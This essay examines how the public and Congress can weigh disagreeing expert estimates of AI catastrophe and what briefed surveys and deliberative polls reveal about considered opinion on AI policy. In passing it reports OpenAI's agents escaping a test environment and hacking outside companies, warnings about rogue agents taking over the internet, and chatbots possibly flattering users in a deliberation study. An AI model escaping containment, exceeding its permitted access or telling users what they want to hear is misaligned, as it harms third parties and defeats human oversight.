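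In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean raised by some very large answers. On another question, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this figure and describes a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. Researchers may well agree that the danger deserves attention, but they disagree about its size, since the other 62% evidently put the chance below 10%.

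In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Two experts who agree about how dangerous such AI would be can therefore give very different overall estimates because they disagree about when it will arrive. An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts made up about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

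AI researchers disagree partly because they use the same words differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they thought 18 of the 24 were at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Yet the median forecaster on the expert panel gave AI only a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress. The two groups almost certainly had different outcomes in mind. The 24 risks included fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" presumably included harms much less severe than mass death.

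Researchers agree more about whether faster or slower progress is safer. Optimists and pessimists on the forecasting panel both thought that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

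Deferring to the experts wouldn't always calm the public. The panel's median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared with the public's estimate of 35%.

### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

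A novice can't check most of the premises in experts' arguments, but Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although a smooth speaker can create the same impression. This test helps little with AI, because serious people on both sides have answers to the other side's objections. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament that paid participants for persuading each other about existential risks, and few of them changed their minds. If people who studied the arguments for months couldn't settle the matter, a novice is unlikely to settle it by watching a debate.

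The public can't choose between the two sides by comparing credentials. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun.

Ruth might look for people who specialize in AI safety rather than in building AI. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. The research may give people good reasons to worry, or worried people may be more likely to read it. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard had a median estimate of about 50% before anyone spoke, ten times the median in Grace's survey, so the subject does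 attract people who are already alarmed.

### Counting the people who agree

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay calling for a slower pace. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. (President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.)

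Goldman warns against relying only on the number of experts on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru does alone. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong.

Suppose Ruth initially sees a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Amodei says. She also thinks he would be twice as likely to publish his essay if he were right as if he were wrong. Reading it should raise her estimate to about 18%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9. If each of the other three had reached the same conclusion independently, and his agreement were as strong evidence as Amodei's essay, the odds would be 16 to 9 and her estimate would be 64%. If all three would have endorsed the essay whether or not it was right, her estimate should stay at 18%.

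The three men's views are probably only partly independent. They were responding to the same essay on the same day, under the same political pressure, but each runs a laboratory and has his own evidence. In July OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and Altman had paused the company's training of new models. Musk's agreement also carries some weight because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

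The 1,200 signatures have a similar problem, since everyone signed the same text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said after the break-ins that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt, so the OpenAI employees who signed were not necessarily defying their boss. The signers wanted the ability to slow AI development but did not call for a pause, and they disagree about much else, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A senator can fairly cite the letter as evidence that many people in the industry want that ability, but not as evidence of how likely they think a disaster is.

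### What the experts stand to gain

Ruth can investigate an expert's interests more easily than his arguments. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew nothing about cancer could sensibly give more weight to an unfavorable report if a drug company had paid for it.

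By that reasoning, the heads of AI companies deserve extra weight when they give warnings, because they are admitting that their own products are dangerous. But David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor them. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

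Sacks's test is reasonable, because a claim that goes against the speaker's interests is harder to explain by self-interest. So far the companies have made modest sacrifices. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period of its own. These steps make it more likely that the executives' warnings are sincere, though the warnings could still be wrong.

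Experts outside the companies have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research field may exaggerate its results to attract funding, and that outsiders can hardly detect the exaggeration. Safety researchers depend on donors who worry about AI, while people who reassure the public may own shares in AI companies or sell them chips. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do if every available expert might be biased, and suspects this is usually the case. If so, Ruth would do better to look for agreement between people with opposite interests than to search for one disinterested expert.

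### The record of past forecasts

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right is probably an expert.

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the use of AI in November 2026. This suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress, though one surprise doesn't discredit a panel, since things with a 6% chance do happen.

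This matters for estimating the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe. The same panel put the chance of deaths on a vast scale at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who trusts both figures and learns that progress is faster than the panel expected should raise their own estimate toward 10%.

Other predictions are harder to score. Amodei warned in September that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. If nothing like this has happened by mid-March 2027, he won't have been wrong, because he said only that it could. People could judge his record only if he made many such predictions and gave each a probability. Even exact forecasts can depend on how the event is defined. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI model on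 safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### Tests for a layperson

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge which scientists to trust. Like Goldman, she would have Ruth check each scientist's expertise, for example whether he does research in the field, and look for reasons to doubt his honesty, such as conflicts of interest or misleading use of statistics.

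She adds a test of responsibility, which is whether a person answers his critics. In her example, someone who denies evolution insists that no fossils link one species to another. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the whale, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the denier hasn't answered.

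That test would help Ruth dismiss people who repeat a claim about AI and ignore every objection to it. But it would leave her with too many researchers to choose between, because plenty on both sides publish their reasons and reply to each other. Anderson also treats it as a bad sign when someone takes a claim to the press before making the case to other experts. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe takes place in essays, open letters and posts on X, so a reader who applied this criterion strictly would have to trust nearly everyone less.

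Anderson's last test is whether the trustworthy experts agree. They do on climate change. She cites a review of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Surveys of AI researchers show no comparable agreement on the chance of a catastrophe. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment when there is no consensus. Ruth can do that, but if a legislature does, companies will go on building AI while it waits.

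*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that philosophers should stop looking for a way to pick the right expert, because the proposed methods don't reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs. This seems too pessimistic, since novices can at least rule some people out by checking their interests and whether they have answered objections. But it fairly describes what happens when Ruth tries to choose between Bengio and LeCun.

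### Averaging the estimates

If nobody can tell which experts are right, Congress might combine their estimates. If half the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half put it at 20%, the simple average is about 10%.

Forecasters often use another method, the *geometric mean of odds*. A chance of 0.1% is odds of about 0.001 to 1, and a chance of 20% is odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying these gives 0.00025, whose square root is about 0.016. Odds of 0.016 to 1 are a chance of about 1.6%. A law forbidding any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would ban this one under the plain average but allow it under the geometric mean, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

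The right way to average experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. Suppose one group puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, because they have different theories of how AI works. If one theory is right and Congress has no idea which, each estimate has an even chance of being correct, and the overall risk is the plain average, about 10%. If instead the experts are looking at the same evidence and misjudging it at random, as likely to multiply the true odds by ten as to divide them by ten, the errors cancel in the geometric mean of their odds, and the plain average is too high.

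One weakness of geometric means is that they depend heavily on tiny numbers. If the optimists said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%, while the plain average would hardly move. Few people could explain why they chose one of those numbers over the other. The *Dissolving AI Risk* model uses the geometric mean by default, but its author accepts in an online discussion that there is also a reasonable case for the plain average.

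The median has the same problem. If 51 optimists estimate 0.1% and 50 pessimists estimate 20%, the median is 0.1%, but it jumps to 20% if one optimist changes sides. In Grace's survey, a limit of 10% would have fallen between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2%.

This would matter in practice under the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which favors a legal risk limit enforced by outside assessors. Its example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month, which could add up to about 11% in a year. Assessors would surely disagree, so the law would have to state how to combine their estimates. In the example of the two groups, someone as cautious as Ruth, who would refuse any risk above 1%, doesn't need to choose a method because 1.6% and 10% are both too high.

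### Whether to use such estimates at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject both averages. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 0.38%.

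Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can help the public decide whom to defer to. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster exaggerates every danger less likely than that, some of them enormously. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second was worse. Pooling forecasts won't help if the forecasters share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasters do, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it.

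They also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider every estimate of extinction risk such a belief, so the state shouldn't use one to justify restricting AI development. Someone who wants to build on a freely available model, for example, could fairly ask why she should give it up because of a number nobody can explain to her.

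The first part of this argument is strong. Nobody should write a law as if 5% or 16.2% were a measurement. But estimates that bad can't show that the risk is small either. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter was then called. They had written that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and he asked how they could know that.

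The argument about legitimacy is weaker because inaction is also a choice. If Congress lets a company build a system that might kill people, it exposes them to danger based on another contested belief, that the danger is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whoever wants to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That rule works when people risk only themselves. But if a man wants to store an untested chemical next to a bakery, the town must limit either his freedom to store it or the baker's freedom from the danger. Governments already keep new medicines off the market until their makers show they are safe enough, even when reasonable people disagree about whether they are.

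Precaution also needs a limit, or governments would spend their budgets preparing for an alien invasion, to use Narayanan and Kapoor's example. There is more evidence about the risks of AI than about those of aliens. Two years after their essay appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies. The incident shows that a leading laboratory can lose control of its systems for a while, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 20%.

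Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would add that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Independent safety testing could meet both conditions because it might catch both ordinary and catastrophic failures. A ban on frontier development would be very hard to justify if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts much more against bans than against the safety standards that most poll respondents want.

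### Whether disagreement gives lay opinion more weight

Polls can't settle researchers' disagreement about how dangerous AI is. If one surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 0.1% chance of killing her and another says 20%, she can't find out who is right by asking people with no medical training. Two thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, but their opinion isn't expert evidence about the size of that risk.

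But the decision about the operation is still Ruth's. She may go ahead, refuse, or pay for more tests, and how cautious she should be when surgeons disagree depends partly on what she values. Similarly, how cautious a country should be when AI researchers disagree depends partly on what its people value, so officials have a weaker case for citing experts to overrule the public when the experts are divided.

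How much public opinion matters when experts disagree depends on what they disagree about. In the notation used earlier, Congress adopts a rule if *r* (the other reasons) plus *wp* (public opinion) is greater than zero. Suppose one group of experts puts *r* at 10 and another puts it at −10. If Congress can't choose between them, it may treat *r* as roughly zero, and then even a small *wp* will decide whether the rule is adopted. Now suppose the groups put *r* at 2 and 40. They disagree just as strongly about the size of the danger, but both favor the rule, so Congress doesn't need public opinion to choose. Slowing frontier development may be closer to this second case than the range of estimates suggests, since more than half of the researchers in Sandle's report favored slowing or stopping. Public opinion could matter more for an outright ban, because experts may well disagree about whether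 *r* is positive.

Congress would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Ruth is afraid of AI because she heard about Amodei's essay, and Congress has already included the essay in *r*, her belief that AI is dangerous adds no new information. But her unwillingness to accept the danger is new information, because Amodei can't decide for her how much risk she should bear.

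## What people say about AI policy after briefing and discussion

Ruth might become more or less willing to accept the danger from AI if she first heard the best arguments on each side. Researchers try to measure this kind of considered opinion in two main ways. In a *briefed survey*, people read balanced arguments at home before answering. In a *deliberative poll*, they also discuss the issue with one another and question experts.

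### Reading the arguments first

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran a briefed survey of 1,202 American adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes about 20 minutes and begins with what AI can do, such as detecting tumors early, and harms it has already caused. It then describes a proposal to test new AI programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. Before being used, each program would have to pass government or independent tests for legal compliance, security and bias.

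Respondents next read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between sides, and rate how convincing each is. They then read the proposal again, rate how acceptable it is from 0 to 10, and say whether they favor or oppose it. Experts from each side checked that the briefing was accurate and the arguments were the strongest available, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The argument that caution would hurt innovation, for example, draws on papers by the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, the think tank that accused Blue Rose of loaded polling.

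Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against testing convincing, and between 77% and 84% found each argument for it convincing. At the end, 79% favored testing and 20% opposed it.

The most successful argument against the proposal was that federal bureaucrats would build their own political bias into the tests, which 69% found convincing. An argument for the proposal, citing a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, was convincing to 84%. So at least 53% (69 + 84 − 100) must have found both convincing. Zaller and Feldman described the same ambivalence, but these respondents had just considered ten arguments.

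Although 79% of respondents favored the proposal, only 70% rated it above 5, which the questionnaire labeled "just tolerable". At least 9% therefore favored a proposal they found tolerable at best.

Support for testing rose with education, from 75% of people who had not gone beyond high school to 93% of those with postgraduate degrees. A degree doesn't necessarily teach someone how AI works, but if support for regulation came from ignorance, we would expect less-educated people to support testing more.

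In February 2024, the program had put the same arguments to 3,610 registered voters for *Artificial Intelligence: A National Survey of Registered Voters* (2024), and 81% had favored testing. Respondents in the later survey found the arguments against testing more convincing. The share who accepted that caution would hurt innovation rose from 51% to 60%, and the share who thought the market would solve the problem rose from 49% to 59%, but support for testing fell by only 2 points. Differences between the samples may explain part of these changes, because the earlier survey included only registered voters.

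One weakness is that the briefing twice compares testing AI to testing new drugs before the arguments begin. Respondents later read an opposing argument that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs", but by then they have already read the comparison as background information rather than as one side's claim. This probably increases support for the proposal, though nobody has measured by how much.

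### Whether the arguments changed the totals

The 2025 survey asked people for their verdict only after they had read the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. In February 2026 the program asked another 2,509 adults about many of the same proposals and reported the results in *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The questionnaire it used that summer in competitive states and districts, *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), describes each proposal in a sentence or two and gives no arguments. The February national survey probably used the same short questions. If so, its results can be roughly compared with those from 2025.

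| Proposal | Support after reading arguments | Support on a short question, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government test before use | 79% (2025) | 78% |
| Government audits of programs in use | 78% (2025) | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) | 80% (2025) | 86% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% (2025) | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% (2025) | 79% |
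| New federal agency for AI | 74% (2024) | 80% |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% (2024) | 77% |

Support was 2 points higher on average when people had not read the arguments, and no proposal differed by more than 6 points. The surveys took place up to two years apart, so events in between could have hidden a larger effect. A better test would give the arguments to a randomly chosen half of one sample. The program also picked the 2026 proposals because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties, so the table can't include any AI policy that people support at first but reject after reading the arguments against it.

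Still, an official who dismisses the 78% as uninformed has to explain why people who had read ten arguments gave almost the same answer. For these proposals, a low-information poll seems to predict fairly well what people say after reading. A briefed survey doesn't show whether the poll also predicts what they would say after arguing with each other, because respondents can't ask questions and don't have to defend their opinions.

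### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994. With small variations, it has six steps:

1. A polling firm asks a sample of the population for their views on a list of proposals.
2. The organizers invite some of these people, chosen at random, to deliberate. The others form a control group.
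3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which advisers with different views have checked.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. Experts who disagree with each other answer the questions in front of all the participants.
6. Participants and the control group answer the original questions again.

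The study needs a control group because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for an AI rule rises by 8 points among participants, and by 3 points in the control group because an AI accident was in the news that weekend. Deliberation then accounts for about 5 of the 8 points.

Stanford now runs many of these events by video. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026) describes software that puts speakers in a queue, gives each one up to 45 seconds, and lets the group vote to move on. According to democracy.community, Fishkin thinks small groups overcome "rational ignorance" because each person has one voice in ten instead of one in millions. This partly answers Caplan's worry that voters face no consequences for false beliefs, since the other nine people will notice if someone hasn't read the briefing.

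Deliberation can change opinions a great deal, so if opinions on AI hardly move in a deliberative poll, it isn't because the method never changes minds. In 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for America in One Room. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after participants looked at the cost.

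### Deliberations on AI

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. As Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a machine and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with one. The share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the share in each of the other three countries rose by between 4 and 9 points.

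These results describe a public that had known ChatGPT for less than a year, so the levels are out of date, but the way opinions changed is still informative. In Spain and the United States, the share of participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points over the weekend, while participants as a group became more positive about AI.

Discussion may not explain all of the new optimism. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so some people evidently tried a chatbot because of the event. Using the chatbot, rather than hearing the arguments, may have made them more optimistic.

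Total support for a proposal can change by only 4 or 5 points even when individuals change their views much more. Goyal and colleagues measured these individual changes with a statistic called *Kendall's tau*. For every pair of participants, they checked whether the one who supported a proposal more before the event still did afterwards. If *C* pairs keep their order and *D* pairs swap, then, ignoring ties, tau is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*). It equals 1 if no pairs swap and 0.5 if a quarter of them do. On 93% of the questions at the 2023 forum, tau was lower among participants than in the control group, which had only answered the survey twice. Participants had switched between support and doubt, in both directions, beyond the random switching that any repeated survey would show.

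A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, though. Goyal and colleagues also studied transcripts from a 2021 deliberation on climate, the economy and political reform, which involved 617 people from American colleges. Groups tended to move toward the side their members had spoken in favor of, and moved further when speakers gave reasons and examples. New information had no comparable effect. These are correlations, but they suggest that Ruth's considered opinion would depend partly on which nine people she met. Averaging over many groups evens out this effect in the national result, but it doesn't remove the effect on her own opinion.

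Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and three colleagues asked participants in a Norwegian deliberation about the government using AI to decide where to settle refugees, run a welfare-to-work program and help decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, according to a summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. This is the best evidence so far for the deficit model as applied to AI, because the study had a control group and the change can therefore be attributed to the event. But participants both learned facts and talked to each other there, so the study can't show that knowledge alone caused the change. Participants could also support a welfare office's use of AI and still want someone to test the software first.

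Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. But they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before it completes an action.

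People can therefore become more hopeful about AI and still support rules for it. The evidence is indirect, because the Meta and Norwegian events measured attitudes to AI, while the Maryland surveys measured support for regulation among different people. But many of the AI experts Pew surveyed were also both hopeful about AI and in favor of rules. These studies give no support to officials who expect a better-informed public to stop asking for rules, and little to campaigners who expect it to become more alarmed.

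### Talking to an AI model instead

A weekend of discussion is expensive to organize, so researchers have tried cheaper substitutes. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the American part of the Meta forum.

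The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, both on the political questions and on the questions about chatbots. The conversations about travel had no such effect. The six models had very similar effects.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations, whereas in the deliberative polls it had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given users the answers they wanted to hear. A Republican and a Democrat who each spend ten minutes with a model that agrees with them will both leave feeling they were right, but in Fishkin's groups they would have had to answer each other.

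Using AI models to brief the public on AI policy also creates a conflict of interest. If a company's model explains the case for regulating that company, the company has an obvious reason to adjust the explanation. The similarity between the models is somewhat reassuring, but all of them come from companies that such rules could affect.

Another possibility is to let AI models deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 746 people, who had to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Participants tried joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. They preferred sending an agent to leaving the decision to a single model, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves,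 and their views changed more when they did.

An agent that attends a discussion in someone's place represents the opinion that person had beforehand, which is a problem for anyone who wants considered opinion. In trials with simulated people, agents also gained influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, so an agent's prompt could matter more than the quality of its reasons. Leaving people out altogether works even worse, since *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that simulated deliberators failed to reproduce the results of a real deliberative poll on nuclear reactors in South Korea.

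### Who takes part

The people who deliberate may differ from those who don't. For the Meta forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, which people volunteer to join. About a third said they were interested in the event. The organizers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 took part, 38.9% of those invited and less than a tenth of those interviewed.

YouGov weighted the results so that the participants matched each country's population in age, gender and education, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as curiosity about technology. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may well like them more than other people do. If so, the 54.4% who ended up positive overestimates the share of all Americans who would be positive after deliberating.

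The change from 49.8% to 54.4% is less exposed to this problem because it compares the same people before and after. But unequal dropout could have skewed the comparison with the control group. Random assignment made the two groups similar at first. About 74% of the control group then completed the second survey, which took a few minutes, while fewer than 40% of those invited to the weekend attended.

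The Maryland survey took much less effort to complete, but only 7.9% responded, and they too belonged to panels that anyone can volunteer for. The survey would have to overstate support for government testing by 30 points to be wrong about the majority. But a 5-point error could easily change the conclusion on a closer question, such as how long a waiting period should last.

### Who chooses the questions

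Companies have helped organize several of these deliberations. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. It also worked with Stanford on *AI Wearables*, in which 550 people in the United States and India discussed devices such as smart glasses. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the forum on agents. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked that forum's briefing for balance, and there is no sign that the companies slanted it.

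A company can shape a forum's results by influencing its topic, even if the briefing is balanced. Participants in the Meta forum considered which principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. They could say that a chatbot should admit to being a machine, but the proposals gave them no way to say that Meta should build chatbots more slowly or let an outsider test them. This scope is reasonable for a company that wants advice on its products. But the results are evidence of how people want chatbots to behave, and a lobbyist who cited them as public consent to the industry's plans would be misusing them.

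Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation Stanford held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act. The 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67, discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, and the legal duties of companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. Because the agenda came from a legislature, participants could consider what the law should require of a company, which participants in the Meta forum could not do.

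With 52 people, the event was small for that purpose. Even with perfect random sampling, its percentages would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it would be hard to tell whether Coloradans differ from other Americans. The act covers algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets an apartment, and not generative AI like chatbots. The Maryland questions on testing and audits deal with much the same subject. A senator can therefore use this kind of evidence with some confidence for a bill on hiring software, but with much less for one on frontier AI.

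Economic policy is also getting more attention. In August 2026, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* described a survey that included arguments for and against 79 policies, from taxes on AI to wage insurance. CSAIP works with Blue Rose Research and says it doesn't simply endorse the most popular policies.

### The missing deliberations on catastrophe

Loss of human control over AI, the danger that most divides AI researchers, has had the least deliberation. The closest case is the 2024 Maryland survey's question about a treaty on large-scale AI. The briefing said that some experts fear such systems could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others consider this unrealistic. The argument for the treaty, which included the possibility that AI might "go rogue" and try to eliminate humans, was convincing to 85% of respondents. The argument against it, that an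 international agency would have too much power over private companies, was convincing to 58%. In the end, 77% favored the treaty.

This is useful evidence that people still support international rules after being warned about their dangers. But the treaty left most of its rules for governments to negotiate later, and hardly anyone opposes one of its stated goals, that humans should always be able to shut AI systems down. Respondents did not have to consider how much the treaty might slow medical research, or what should happen if China refused to sign. The 2025 survey no longer included the question.

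A deliberation on slowing frontier AI would be harder to organize than one on loan software. An honest briefing would have to include both Bengio's high estimate of the danger and LeCun's very low one, and no panel of experts could tell participants which was right. Participants could still question both sides about a specific proposal, such as Amodei's waiting period, and then say whether they would accept the delay. If their answers depended on which expert they believed, Congress would learn that the disagreement was mainly about facts. If most wanted to wait even after hearing LeCun's case, Congress would have much better evidence than any existing poll provides of how much caution people want when experts can't agree.

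## Whether a small deliberating group can speak for the public

Nobody has yet held such a deliberation on slowing frontier AI, but the result of one could easily conflict with the polls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll in which 63% favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place.

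Suppose that 70% of the public favors a pause. A *mini-public*, a small group chosen by lot or sampling to deliberate on behalf of everyone else, then spends a weekend on the question. At the start, 70% of its 500 members also favor a pause, but by the end only 45% do. Congress then has to decide whether to follow the majority of the public or the majority of the mini-public.

### The case for following the group

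Fishkin would follow the deliberating group over ordinary polls, which he thinks mostly record impressions of headlines. He reasons that the group's members resemble everyone else except that they have heard both sides, so their final answers show what the whole public would think if it had done the same. He compares the choice to one between a jury's votes before and after a trial, where nobody would convict a defendant on the first vote.

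In 2011, when the Japanese government was considering private pension accounts, Fishkin's method was used to test public support for them. Support among participants fell from 69% to 29% once they understood that they would bear the risk of bad investments. The government eventually took much the same view.

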